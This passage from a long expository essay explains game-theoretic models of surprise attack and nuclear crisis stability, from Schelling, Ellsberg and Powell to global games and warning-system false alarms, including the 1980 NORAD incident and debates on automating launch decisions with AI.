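On the right-hand side, the numerator, h, is what A loses by attacking an enemy who would have waited, and the denominator, s, is what A loses by waiting for an enemy who attacks. With h at 0.5, raising s from 0.5 to 2 lowers the threshold from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. Vulnerable forces on one side can therefore lower the threshold for both governments. If B can destroy most of A's bombers on the ground, A loses more by waiting for an attack (a larger s), and B loses less by attacking (a smaller h).

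### When attack is best whatever the other side does

If h is greater than 1, a successful surprise attack is better than peace, and fear no longer affects the choice. Suppose h is 1.2. If B waits, A gets 1.2 by attacking and 1 by waiting. If B attacks, A gets 0 by attacking and −1.2 by waiting. B faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each side would attack even if it were confident that the other would wait.

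A government can come to prefer attack without wanting any new prize, because the choice depends on the value of attack relative to peace, and peace can get worse. If the value of attack stays at 0.5 while the value of peace falls from 1 to 0.6, the risk of being struck above which attack is the better choice drops from 50 per cent to 1 − 0.5/0.6, or about 17 per cent. Once peace is worth less than 0.5, attack is best at any level of risk. Japan's leaders seem to have reasoned this way in 1941.

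Doubt about achieving surprise, by contrast, favours waiting. If an attack has only a chance Q of surprising the enemy, and otherwise ends like a simultaneous attack, Qh replaces h in the rule. A government with h at 1.2 and an even chance of surprise has an effective advantage of 0.6, and it should wait while P is below 40 per cent. If Blackett's doubts about surprise are right, they matter a great deal, because they can make an otherwise certain war avoidable.

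Schelling noticed that a government can be better off if it is unable to surprise its enemy. Suppose h is 0.5, B has a 60 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, and A has a low chance of doing so. A gets 0.2 by attacking and 0.1 by waiting, so it should attack. B can work this out and attacks as well, so both end up with 0. If A could not surprise B, it would get nothing by attacking, so it would wait and keep the 0.1. B would then no longer need to fear a deliberate attack. Schelling compared the rivals to distrustful business partners who keep two padlocks on a shared vault, and argued that if one partner cannot afford his padlock, the other should buy it for him.

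### Why the fear does not build up

When Schelling worked through the burglar story, he found that fear does not grow step by step between rational players who know these numbers. This finding is much less well known than the story itself.

Suppose that h is 0.5 and that each side has a background risk of 20 per cent. A's leaders see that 20 per cent is below the 50 per cent threshold and decide to wait. They then ask whether B might attack out of fear of them. B faces the same 20 per cent risk and can make the same comparison, so fear gives B no reason to attack, and the chance that it attacks stays at 20 per cent. The third and fourth steps therefore add nothing. The chance that at least one side attacks is 36 per cent, which is alarming, but all of it comes from the two background risks.

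If B's background risk rises to 80 per cent, A should attack. B would have been content to wait, since A's background risk is only 20 per cent. But B knows that A will attack, so B attacks as well, and war is certain. The risk therefore either stays at its background level or jumps to certainty, depending only on whether the larger of the two background risks has passed the threshold.

Schelling got the same result when he let the players move in turn, with each turn standing for one more round of "he thinks I think". Background risks add up over a long game, so a 1 per cent risk at each turn comes to about 50 per cent over 69 turns. But the players can see this total from the start. If it is above the limit, whoever has the first turn attacks at once, and if it is below, nobody chooses to attack at any turn. A value of P is therefore meaningless without a time period, because a risk that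 is easy to bear for the length of a crisis may be too large over ten years.

Fear does build up by degrees if the two men shoot out of nerves. Suppose each man's chance of firing is 10 per cent plus half of whatever chance he sees in the other. Each man's 10 per cent adds 5 points to the other's chance, which adds 2.5 points to his own, and so on until both chances settle at 20 per cent. If each man instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both chances climb to 100 per cent. Schelling thought that a government deciding by vote might behave similarly, because greater danger would persuade more members and make a majority for attack more likely. But the two men are not choosing the better of two actions, so he needed a second model for a single rational decision-maker, which he based on warning systems that make mistakes.

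### Where the first doubt comes from

Schelling deliberately left open what P stands for. The other side may be irrational, it may prefer to attack because its payoffs differ from what everyone assumed, or someone may send the bombers by mistake. If none of these can happen and h is below 1, neither side has any reason to attack an opponent who plans to wait.

The claim that rational leaders are enough to produce a war is too strong, because when h is below 1 in this model, they attack only if they also have some doubt about each other. I don't think this refutes the claim, since leaders who attack because of a real 5 per cent risk may have made no mistake themselves. But the model starts from a possible failure of reason, information or control and shows how clear-headed people would respond to it.

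The peaceful result also depends on an assumption, because mutual attack is still an equilibrium when P is zero. Schelling assumed that if both players see that peace is best for them both, they will choose it. He admitted that this is questionable when peace is only slightly better than a successful attack, since either player might then strike to be safe. His players also have only two choices, and the political scientist Robert Powell later objected that a frightened government can back down instead.

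### How little doubt is needed

In practice, each government estimates h from its own secret studies, so the two estimates will differ a little. Game theorists have since found that even this small difference can produce the spiral that Schelling was looking for.

The result uses *risk dominance*, an idea from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a symmetrical game with two equilibria, the risk-dominant one is where each player makes the choice that does better against an opponent equally likely to make either choice. Against such an opponent, waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.5h and attacking is worth 0.5h. Peace is therefore risk-dominant when h is below 0.5, and mutual attack when h is above 0.5, even though both players would still much prefer peace.

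That alone is no reason for players to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. But they have no alternative in a *global game*, where each player observes the game they are in with a slight error. van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved that this holds for games with two players and two choices each as the errors shrink towards zero.

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain why using a two-investor example with the same structure as the surprise-attack game. Their reasoning, in terms of h, is as follows.

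1. Leaders whose estimate of h is above 1 attack, whatever they expect of the other side.
2. Leaders whose estimate is 0.99 would wait only if the chance of an enemy attack were below about 1 per cent. But the enemy's estimate may well be a little higher than theirs, and if it is above 1 the enemy will attack. So they attack too.
3. Leaders whose estimate is slightly lower know this about everyone above them. For them, too, the risk is greater than they can accept, and they attack.

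Suppose that the two sides' estimates of h differ by more than 0.05 about one time in three. The first round of reasoning lowers the cut-off, the estimate above which leaders attack, from 1 to about 0.93. The next rounds lower it to 0.87 and then 0.82, and it keeps falling until it reaches 0.5. Leaders whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off think the enemy's estimate is as likely to be above it as below, so they face a 50 per cent risk of attack. At that risk, attacking is better only if h is above 0.5. The same reasoning works upwards from leaders whose estimate is below 0 and who would never attack, and it also ends at 0.5. Better intelligence makes the steps smaller but does not change where they end.

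Even if both governments know almost exactly that h is 0.7, and neither is mad, careless or greedy, they will still attack. This happens as long as neither can completely rule out a chain of slightly different estimates that ends with someone for whom attack is better than peace. Morris and Shin call this a "grain of doubt" and note that van Damme linked it to Schelling's analysis of surprise attack. Because of this doubt, the claim about rational leaders still holds for values of h above 0.5, without any accident or irrationality.

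No president is likely to reason through twenty rounds of this, and Morris and Shin do not claim that people do. They treat the result as a short cut, because a player who has no idea what the other will do, and gives each choice even odds, reaches the same decision. That seems to describe some governments in a crisis, but not two that have lived peacefully with each other's weapons for decades and have good reason to expect the peace to continue.

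The result also fails if the two sides share information that is too good. In Morris and Shin's example, there is a single outcome only if private estimates are precise enough relative to public information. With better public information, peace and mutual attack can both be equilibria again, so openness makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Bad public news can also do more damage than its content justifies. Even leaders whose own evidence is good enough to ignore the news will expect the other side's private estimate to be a little worse than theirs, and will therefore act more cautiously, which in this game means being readier to attack.

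### Temptation and fear

Chassang and Padro i Miquel applied these ideas to armed groups that face each other period after period in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010). Each period of peace benefits both groups, and the first attack ends the game. Let V be the value of lasting peace, F the value of attacking first, W the value of a simultaneous attack and S the value of suffering a surprise attack. They assume that F is greater than W and W is greater than S, so if fighting breaks out, each group is better off having attacked first.

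They separate two motives for war. The *predatory* motive, F − V, is what a group gains by attacking a neighbour who would have stayed peaceful. The *preemptive* motive, W − S, is what it gains by attacking a neighbour who is attacking anyway. If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters, and peace can last whenever F is no greater than V. If each has its own very precise but slightly imperfect estimate of the benefits of peace, equally armed groups can keep the peace only when

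V − F > W − S.

With Schelling's payoffs this becomes 1 − h > h, so peace again requires h to be below 0.5.

In the model, peace between unequal rivals survives if the product of what each would lose by attacking a peaceful opponent is larger than the product of their preemptive motives. If both sides have h at 0.8, the first product is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the second is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so peace fails by a wide margin. If A then shelters its bombers, so that in a surprise attack on them B would gain only 0.1 and A would lose only 0.1, while B's bombers stay in the open, the products become 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and peace survives. B is as exposed as before, but it knows that A no longer has much to fear from it.

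Chassang and Padro i Miquel also ask what happens when both sides acquire more weapons. If everyone knows what peace is worth, more weapons always help, because they make war worse for the attacker. If each side is privately uncertain about that value, more weapons can do harm, because they can increase the losses of a surprise attack's victim faster than anyone else's. They suggest that guns may therefore be destabilising while nuclear weapons deter. But their conclusion about nuclear weapons assumes that the preemptive motive is smallest when arsenals are very large, which holds if both sides would be destroyed whoever fired first. Wohlstetter's complaint was that people took this mutual destruction for granted. The paper therefore gives a useful test for vulnerable forces, but no reassurance that such forces will deter an attack.

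### Rare aggressors

In a global game the two sides differ only slightly in what they know, but the spiral can also start when two governments know very little about each other's motives. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied two governments deciding whether to build new weapons, though they note that the choice could also be whether to attack. Each government knows its own cost of building, which may be financial, political or moral, but not the other's. Almost all governments would prefer that neither built, but a few have such low costs that they build whatever the other does.

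These few can lead every government to build, as an invented example shows. Falling behind an armed rival costs 10, getting ahead of an unarmed one gains 0.09, and the cost of building is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Only the 1 per cent of governments with a cost below 0.09 build no matter what. But a government that sees a 1 per cent chance of facing an armed rival will build if its own cost is below about 0.19, so 2.1 per cent of governments build. Repeating the reasoning with this larger risk raises the share to 3.3 per cent, then to 4.6, and after about two dozen rounds to 100. In the only equilibrium both governments build with certainty, although 99 per cent of governments would have preferred that neither did.

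Baliga and Sjöström credit Schelling with the first clear statement of this spiral, but his own calculating players avoided it because each could see exactly how the other would respond to a given risk, which neither government can do here. The spiral also requires costs to vary widely among governments. If 99 per cent of governments had costs between 4 and 6, a 1 per cent risk would persuade none of them to build, and the spiral would go no further. Baliga and Sjöström show that it also stops if both governments know one government's costs. The argument does not rely on risk dominance.

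In Baliga and Sjöström's model, if committed aggressors are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which the two governments first exchange non-binding messages and the probability of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero. Fairly tough governments send the threatening message, because they care most about matching what the other side does and a threat removes the uncertainty. The most aggressive governments pretend to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström warn that this result does not apply to starting a war when the perceived advantage of moving first is large, which is when reassurance would be most valuable, because many governments would then strike even an opponent they expected to wait.

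It is not obvious which kind of uncertainty fits nuclear rivals better. In a later paper, *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, Baliga and Sjöström (2009) doubt that governments are usually as sure of each other's payoffs as a global game requires. They also note that a benign spiral can work against the vicious one. If some governments would never attack, those that are almost as peaceful have less to fear from a rival and can wait, which reassures others. Cold War governments probably knew a good deal about each other's weapons and much less about each other's intentions, so each account fits them in part.

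In all these models, fear on one side increases fear on the other because attacking is more attractive when the other side is about to attack. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) derives this pattern only for conflicts that do little harm and give the first mover a large advantage. In other conflicts, a more aggressive opponent makes a player more inclined to hold back. Nuclear war would do great harm, so the spiral of fear depends on whether firing first would save a country from much of the damage.

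### Ellsberg's strike-or-wait table

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, turned this kind of comparison into a way of judging weapons. In his table, the United States and the Soviet Union each choose to strike or wait. Each side has one payoff for no all-out war, one for striking first and one for being struck first, along with an estimate of the chance that the other will strike during a certain period. Ellsberg wanted planners to ask how a new weapon or base would affect all eight quantities, because many planners looked at only one.

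He called the chance of enemy attack at which a government would be indifferent between striking and waiting its *critical risk*. It follows from his condition for deterrence:

critical risk = (no war − strike first) / (no war − struck first).

With Schelling's payoffs this comes to (1 − h)/(1 + h), which is lower than Schelling's own threshold.

| h | Schelling's threshold | Ellsberg's critical risk |
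|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.5% |

Schelling's and Ellsberg's analyses differ because in Schelling's game the enemy's attack may already be under way, leaving the attacker with a payoff of 0, while Ellsberg gave the attacker the full "strike first" payoff whatever the enemy was planning. Schelling's version suits two sides deciding at the same moment, while Ellsberg's is better for a government deciding whether to attack today because the enemy might strike next week.

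Wohlstetter and Rowen's frightened Soviet leaders expected 10 million dead if they struck first and 150 million if the United States did. If those leaders cared only about the number of their own dead, Ellsberg's formula would put their critical risk at 10/150, or about 7 per cent. The American reply would have to kill 75 million to raise that critical risk to 50 per cent. This explains why Wohlstetter and Rowen were not satisfied with a reply that killed 10 million.

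Ellsberg applied this reasoning to the plan to put unprotected missiles in Europe, which Wohlstetter had already criticised as threatening but unable to retaliate. If the missiles raised Soviet deaths in an American first strike from 100 million to 150 million and left Soviet deaths from American retaliation at 10 million, the Soviet critical risk would fall from 10 per cent to 7. Soviet leaders would then need less fear of an American attack to justify striking first. The American critical risk would fall too, since striking first would now work better, and Soviet leaders who understood this would think an American attack more likely.

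Ellsberg also recommended checking how much better waiting is than striking at the current level of fear. A government can be well below its critical risk and still decide to strike if it loses a limited war or faces an uprising at home, because "no war" is then worth less to it. He did not think his table could supply answers and called it "a machine for asking useful questions". The numbers in it are guesses about what foreign leaders value, and a planner who chooses them carelessly can justify almost anything.

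Replacing vulnerable weapons with submarines or sheltered missiles raises the enemy's critical risk, as long as the new weapons do not also make a first strike much more effective. If the enemy would suffer as much after striking first as after being struck, its critical risk is 100 per cent, and it should wait even if it is certain that an attack is coming. Ellsberg warned that a government with a very low critical risk could rationally attack on the kind of ambiguous signal that every warning system occasionally produces.

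## Accounting for warning systems and fast launch decisions

Schelling built a second model of surprise attack around two errors a radar operator can make: mistaking seagulls for bombers and mistaking bombers for seagulls. In his first model, the fear between two calculating governments either stayed at its starting level or led straight to war. Adding warning systems allowed the fear to grow gradually, without either government making a mistake in its reasoning.

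### Misses and false alarms

If a government lets its officers launch bombers on weaker evidence, a real attack is less likely to catch the bombers on the ground, but a false alarm, such as a flock of birds on radar, is more likely to start a war. With a given set of radars, the government can reduce one risk only by increasing the other. Spending more on better equipment can reduce both risks, but the government must still choose how to balance them.

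Suppose a government can run its warning system in two ways.

| Setting | Real attacks detected in time | Chance of attacking on a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 0.1% |
| Sensitive | 90% | 1% |

The first-strike advantage, h, is 0.5. The government's payoff is −0.5 if an enemy attack takes it by surprise and 0 if it detects the attack in time, the same as in a simultaneous attack. If it attacks on a false alarm, it gives up the payoff of 1 from peace. Its mistaken attack might surprise the enemy, but if the enemy's warning system detects 80 per cent of attacks, the expected gain from surprise is only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Each false alarm that leads to an attack therefore reduces the government's expected payoff by 0.9.

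If the risk of an enemy attack is 1 per cent, the sensitive setting saves about 0.002 on average by detecting more attacks but loses about 0.008 through extra false alarms, so the cautious setting is better. At a 10 per cent risk, the sensitive setting is better because it saves 0.02 and loses 0.007. The two settings are equally good at a risk of about 4 per cent. A government with many settings to choose from would move to a slightly more sensitive one each time the risk rose.

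When a government makes its warning system more sensitive, it becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a good reason to make its own system more sensitive too.

### How the fear builds up

In a simple linear model, each side's chance of attacking on a false alarm during a crisis is a base level of 1 per cent plus s times the other side's chance, where s measures how strongly one side responds to danger from the other. Both sides start at 1 per cent and adjust in rounds.

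| s | Start | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.5% | 1.75% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 3% | 10% | no stable point |
| 1.1 | 1% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 15.9% | no stable point |

When the response s is below 1, the risk settles at the base level divided by 1 − s. A response of 0.5 doubles the base level, and a response of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At 1 or above, every round adds at least as much risk as the one before.

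The same arithmetic applied to the two nervous gunmen, but they fired out of fear, whereas each government here chooses the best setting for the danger it faces. Schelling showed that the build-up stops if the product of the two sides' responses is below 1, so they need not respond equally. If a jumpy government with a response of 1.5 faced a calmer one with a response of 0.5, they would settle at 10 per cent and 6 per cent respectively. Keeping the settings secret does not help, because the same resting point is still an equilibrium when each side understands the other's equipment but cannot see its setting.

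The linear version probably understates the danger at high levels of fear, because s is not constant. As the risk nears the threshold where deliberate attack becomes its best choice, a government becomes almost indifferent between attacking and waiting. Attacking by mistake would then leave it barely worse off than waiting, so it will accept far more false alarms to avoid missing a real attack.

However, a rival that makes its warning system more sensitive becomes harder to surprise, so an attacker would lose more by attacking it mistakenly. If h is 0.9 and the rival's system improves from detecting 20 per cent of attacks to detecting 80 per cent, the loss from a mistaken attack rises from 0.28 to 0.82. The risk at which the sensitive setting becomes worthwhile then rises from about 0.7 per cent to 2 per cent. If the rival's false alarms increased only a little, its better warning would calm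 both sides.

### Why both sides might do better with no warning

In Schelling's symmetrical game, two equally placed governments would both gain by giving up their warning systems. In a surprise attack, the attacker gains what the victim loses, and each side is equally likely to be the victim. These gains and losses cancel on average, so the value of the game to each side is the chance that neither attacks. If each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking for reasons unrelated to warning, that value is 0.99², or about 0.98. If warning systems give each side a further 2 per cent chance of attacking on a false alarm, the value falls to about 0.94.

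Neither government would give up its system alone, because it would then suffer more surprise attacks while still facing the other's false alarms. This is a prisoner's dilemma about alert rules rather than about whether to attack.

This result depends heavily on the victim losing exactly what the attacker gains. In a nuclear war the victim would probably lose much more. If h is 0.5 and each system detects 90 per cent of attacks, two equal governments do better with warning only once the loss from being surprised reaches about 6, on the scale where peace is worth 1. Unequal governments may disagree about whether to keep warning. Schelling found that the side less likely to attack without provocation may want to keep some, since it has more to fear from the other, and might need compensation to give it up.

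When h is greater than 1, war would be certain without warning systems, and the two governments can keep the peace only if those systems are likely enough to detect an attack. At h = 1.2, each system has to detect more than one in six attacks, so both sides must accept some false alarms.

The rivals might agree to use less sensitive settings, but such an agreement would be hard to check because inspectors can count radars but cannot see how long a commander will wait to be sure. The victim of a violation could not seek damages either, because it might first learn of the violation when the bombers arrived. Inspectors could confirm that a country had no warning system, but an agreement to have none is useless when h is above 1. Schelling thought governments might have to make changes that their rivals could observe, such as making their own forces less capable of surprise attack. A richer government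 might also pay to improve its rival's warning system.

Fear of a third country limits how far two nuclear rivals can agree to slow their launch decisions. Schelling imagined two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building, each of whom might mistake the other for a burglar and shoot. Both would be safer if they agreed to be a little slower to fire, but the burglar limits how slow they can safely be.

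### Launch on warning

Schelling (1960) argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that accidents do not cause wars, because someone still has to decide how to respond. How long they have to decide depends on how well their weapons would survive an attack. He reasoned that flying armed bombers around the clock might cause more accidents than keeping them on the ground, but would give a government more time to find out what a strange signal means, because some of its force would be safe in the air. Its rival, knowing this, would have less reason to fear a hasty attack.

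Vulnerable missiles create the opposite pressure, to fire quickly. In the earlier example, two warheads aimed at each of 1,000 silos left an average of 40 missiles. If the defender fires before the warheads arrive, it can use all 1,000. Firing retaliatory weapons on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has landed, is called *launch on warning*. The threat of it may deter an attack, but after an alarm leaders must either risk starting a war by mistake or risk losing their forces.

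Even with a good warning system, most alarms can be false. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in 1,000. The system detects 95 per cent of attacks but also gives a false alarm one day in 100. In 100,000 such days there would be 95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so an alarm has only about a 9 per cent chance of being real. If h is 0.5, the threshold for launching is 50 per cent, and leaders should wait. If their forces are so exposed that h is 0.95, the threshold is 5 per cent, and launching is the best choice even though the odds are about ten to one that no attack is coming.

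American officers had to interpret such an alarm at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command headquarters showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, so that they could escape if the attack was real. When the display cleared, the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. The display then showed Soviet ICBMs, and the Pentagon's command centre received signs of submarine-launched missiles as well.

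Within minutes, officers at all the command posts concluded that the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Investigators traced the error to a faulty chip in communications equipment at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which analysed the warning data. The chip cost 46 cents, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The equipment constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip was replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

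Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. They considered it prudent to start the bombers' engines because bombers have only minutes to escape. Their judgment seems right for that night, since crews could shut the engines down again, though missiles in silos have no comparable reversible step. But they also asked whether the officers, who seemed confused once they knew the data were false, could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray signals.

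The case also offers reassurance that people can filter alarms well. Warning satellites detect the heat of missile engines, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. In 1979 officers held 78 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America, on top of 1,544 routine ones. Between the start of 1979 and the report in October 1980, only four cases went to a more senior conference, and no case had ever reached the level that would involve the president.

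The June 1980 alarm did not, however, come during an acute military confrontation. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have been jumpier if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. Reporters at the time asked whether Soviet officers might detect the American alert and begin their own, setting off a chain reaction. A defence official gave no assurance that this could not happen and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones, which in the linear example means he did not know the Soviet value of s.

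After the incident, Strategic Air Command had the equipment repaired and changed its alert rule. Previously, the duty officer had to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Under the new rule, he would usually first compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors. This probably made a mistaken response less likely, but Soviet observers had no way of seeing the change.

Planners can also loosen the rules for launching. The nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair argued that when American planners made launching under attack part of the war plans in the late 1970s, they weakened older safeguards, including waiting for confirmation that an attack was under way. A president might have only three to seven minutes to decide whether to launch.

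Even after both governments know an alarm was false, they may have trouble standing down. Schelling pointed out that if both have gone on full alert, whichever relaxes first gives the other a good opportunity to attack. While they stay on alert, false alarms are more likely and more believable. He recommended that the two governments work out in advance how to stand down together.

### Which states would automate

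In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) writes that American early-warning systems are already partly automated and thinks AI could improve how they process and verify information. Letting software decide that an attack is under way, or launch weapons without human approval, would be more dangerous.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) expects states with the least secure nuclear forces to be the most tempted to trust unreliable software with them. He argues that a state confident of its second strike has little reason to take that risk, while a state that fears losing its forces or leaders within minutes may think it worth taking. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could be more tempted than the United States. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and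 the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to launch.

Such fear can matter even when warning systems are not automated. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes states moving towards hair-trigger alert as attacks on their nuclear forces become more feasible, and having to take increasingly ambiguous signs seriously. In doing so, they move from the cautious setting to the sensitive one.

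The Soviet Perimeter system is the closest historical case. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, and Perimeter was meant to ensure that a launch order would still get through. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In the version the National Security Archive describes, after conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership were met, a few officers in a bunker had to launch rockets that would transmit the order.

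The Soviet Perimeter system supports the claim that insecure states automate retaliation, but it is weaker evidence that they will do so in the most dangerous way, by launching automatically on warning. Because Perimeter responds to nuclear explosions, it might even let leaders wait out a doubtful alarm, knowing that retaliation did not depend on their survival. An automatic response to radar signals would remove that chance to wait.

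States might also automate to make their threats more convincing. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) presents this as a way AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If so, even a state with secure forces might have a reason to automate, contrary to the simplest version of Horowitz's argument.

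Horowitz admits there is too little evidence to settle the matter. Militaries want weapons that work and leaders like to keep control of them, so many may refuse to automate launch decisions even if their forces are vulnerable.

### What machine speed changes

In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other so quickly that they do serious harm before people understand what is happening. He compares it to the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices. Officers who rushed to follow a machine's advice could produce the same result without giving it formal control. Existing hotlines might be too slow to stop such a war.

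In the linear example, speed alone does not change where the risk settles. If s is 0.5, the risk ends at 2 per cent whether each round takes an hour or a second. But if s is 1.1, the risk grows from 1 per cent to 16 per cent by the tenth round and is close to 100 per cent by the twenty-fifth. Governments that reconsider their alert rules once an hour have most of a day to notice the trend and telephone each other. With automated systems that adjust every second, the risk would reach that level in under half a minute.

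Time pressure can also change s, because officers with less time to check whether a rival's alert is defensive have to respond more strongly to the alert itself. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that AI-enabled warfare will shorten the time for human judgment, and that leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, write that current AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information while speeding up escalation.

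Faster software could instead give leaders more time. An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, so the sooner software identifies a launch, the longer leaders have to check that it is real. Horowitz thinks this could reduce pressure for a hasty decision. In the same RAND volume as Brundage, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that advanced AI could help governments predict how a rival will interpret their actions, making misunderstandings less likely. These benefits are plausible, but a government with vulnerable forces might use the time saved to launch earlier.

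Less obviously, distinguishing real alarms from false ones more reliably makes each alarm more likely to be real. Suppose AI reduces false alarms in the crisis example from one day in 100 to one day in 1,000, while still detecting 95 per cent of attacks. The chance that an alarm is real then rises from 9 per cent to about 49 per cent.

| h | Chance needed to justify launching | Old system | Better system |
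|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | wait | wait |
| 0.9 | 10% | wait | launch |
| 0.95 | 5% | launch | launch |

Leaders with h at 0.95 would start a mistaken war a tenth as often as before. Leaders with h at 0.9 would have waited after every alarm from the old system, because a 9 per cent chance of a real attack was too low for them to launch. They would trust the better system enough to launch, so they would start a war by mistake one day in 1,000. Schelling had warned that some improvements in warning could be "perverse" in this way, raising both sides' risk that a false alarm leads to attack. Better warning is safest when leaders can also ignore an alarm without too much risk.

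Nobody can measure the accuracy of such a system against real nuclear attacks. As Horowitz notes, engineers would have to train it on simulated ones, and an enemy might hack or deceive it. Combining all the evidence in one program could also remove a useful check. In June 1980, officers caught the error partly because the satellite and radar data did not match NORAD's message. They would have had less reason to doubt a single high-confidence assessment from software with the same fault.

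Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Kimball considers this principle necessary but points out that governments have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. A human is in the loop whether an officer has ten minutes and independent data or only ten seconds to approve a recommendation. Inspectors would struggle to tell these two arrangements apart because, as Horowitz observes, they cannot directly see how much autonomy a system has.

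## Testing whether a first-strike advantage leads to war

Nuclear rivals lived for years with bombers and missiles that a surprise attack could have destroyed, but none of them attacked. Models in which fear leads to a first strike may leave out something that restrains governments, or the fear may never have been strong enough to make attacking the best choice.

### A crisis that either side can end

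Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied games in which each side would rather strike first than be struck, and showed that four general conditions are enough to keep such games completely stable. He concluded that strategists had paid too much attention to the first-strike advantage, which is only one of several interacting factors.

A simple hypothetical crisis shows how a first-strike advantage can lead to war. Two powers take a limited number of turns, and on each turn the power moving can back down, hold on or strike. Both know all the payoffs, and neither can launch by accident.

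| Outcome | Value to a side |
|---|---|
| It wins the dispute | 10 |
| Neither side gives way | 0 |
| It backs down | −10 |
| It strikes first | −50 |
| The other side strikes first | −100 |

Suppose A's leaders think there is a 60 per cent chance that B will strike. Even if B would otherwise give way, holding on is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −56, while striking is worth −50. If A had only those two choices, as in Schelling's game, it would attack. But A can also back down, which is worth −10, so it should do that instead.

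With these payoffs, A's leaders should never have become so frightened. On the last turn, the side to move will not strike, because it would lose 50 by striking and nothing by holding on. The side that moves just before it knows this, so it has no attack to fear and no reason to strike either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so the chance of a nuclear war is zero, even though striking first is much better than being struck.

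A would do better to strike than to back down if it thought the chance of B attacking anyway was above about 44 per cent. Leaders who expected an attack would also rather strike than submit if backing down meant a loss of 60 instead of 10. Japan's leaders saw their choice in 1941 in roughly this way.

A third nuclear power makes peace harder to guarantee. In *Stability and the lack of control*, a book chapter first printed in 1990, Powell (2009) found that a crisis among M nuclear powers is completely stable if a government would need to think war more than (M − 1)/M likely before striking first. That threshold is 67 per cent for three powers, 80 per cent for five and 89 per cent for nine.

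A simple example gives the same numbers. Three powers each get one chance to strike, in an order none of them knows. The last power can wait safely because no one can attack after its turn. Each power has a one-in-three chance of being last, so even if it expects both others to strike whenever they can, it will put the risk of a later attack at no more than two in three. If a power needs a higher risk than that to justify striking, all three will wait.

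In Schelling's model the threshold is 1 − h, so this condition requires h to be below 1/M. That limit is 0.5 for two powers, the same as in the global games that Morris and Shin describe, and 0.11 for nine. A crisis that fails the condition can still end peacefully, but Powell's result no longer guarantees it.

### Where Powell and Schelling differ

Schelling's and Powell's models differ mainly in the background risk of attack. According to O'Neill (1990), *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, Schelling's players each fear that the other will attack irrationally, while Powell's players have complete information.

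In both models, mutual fear alone does not lead rational governments to war. But Schelling's threshold still matters despite Powell's result, because a government that faces a real 5 per cent chance of an irrational or accidental attack may not be able to remove that chance by making concessions.

The risk of nuclear attack can come from deliberate, rational choices. Wagner (1991), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, modelled governments with incomplete information and an incentive to strike first. He argued that counterforce strategies were meant to convince a rival that there was some chance of a nuclear attack as a last resort. A government could want its rival to believe this even if it was never confident that such an attack would succeed.

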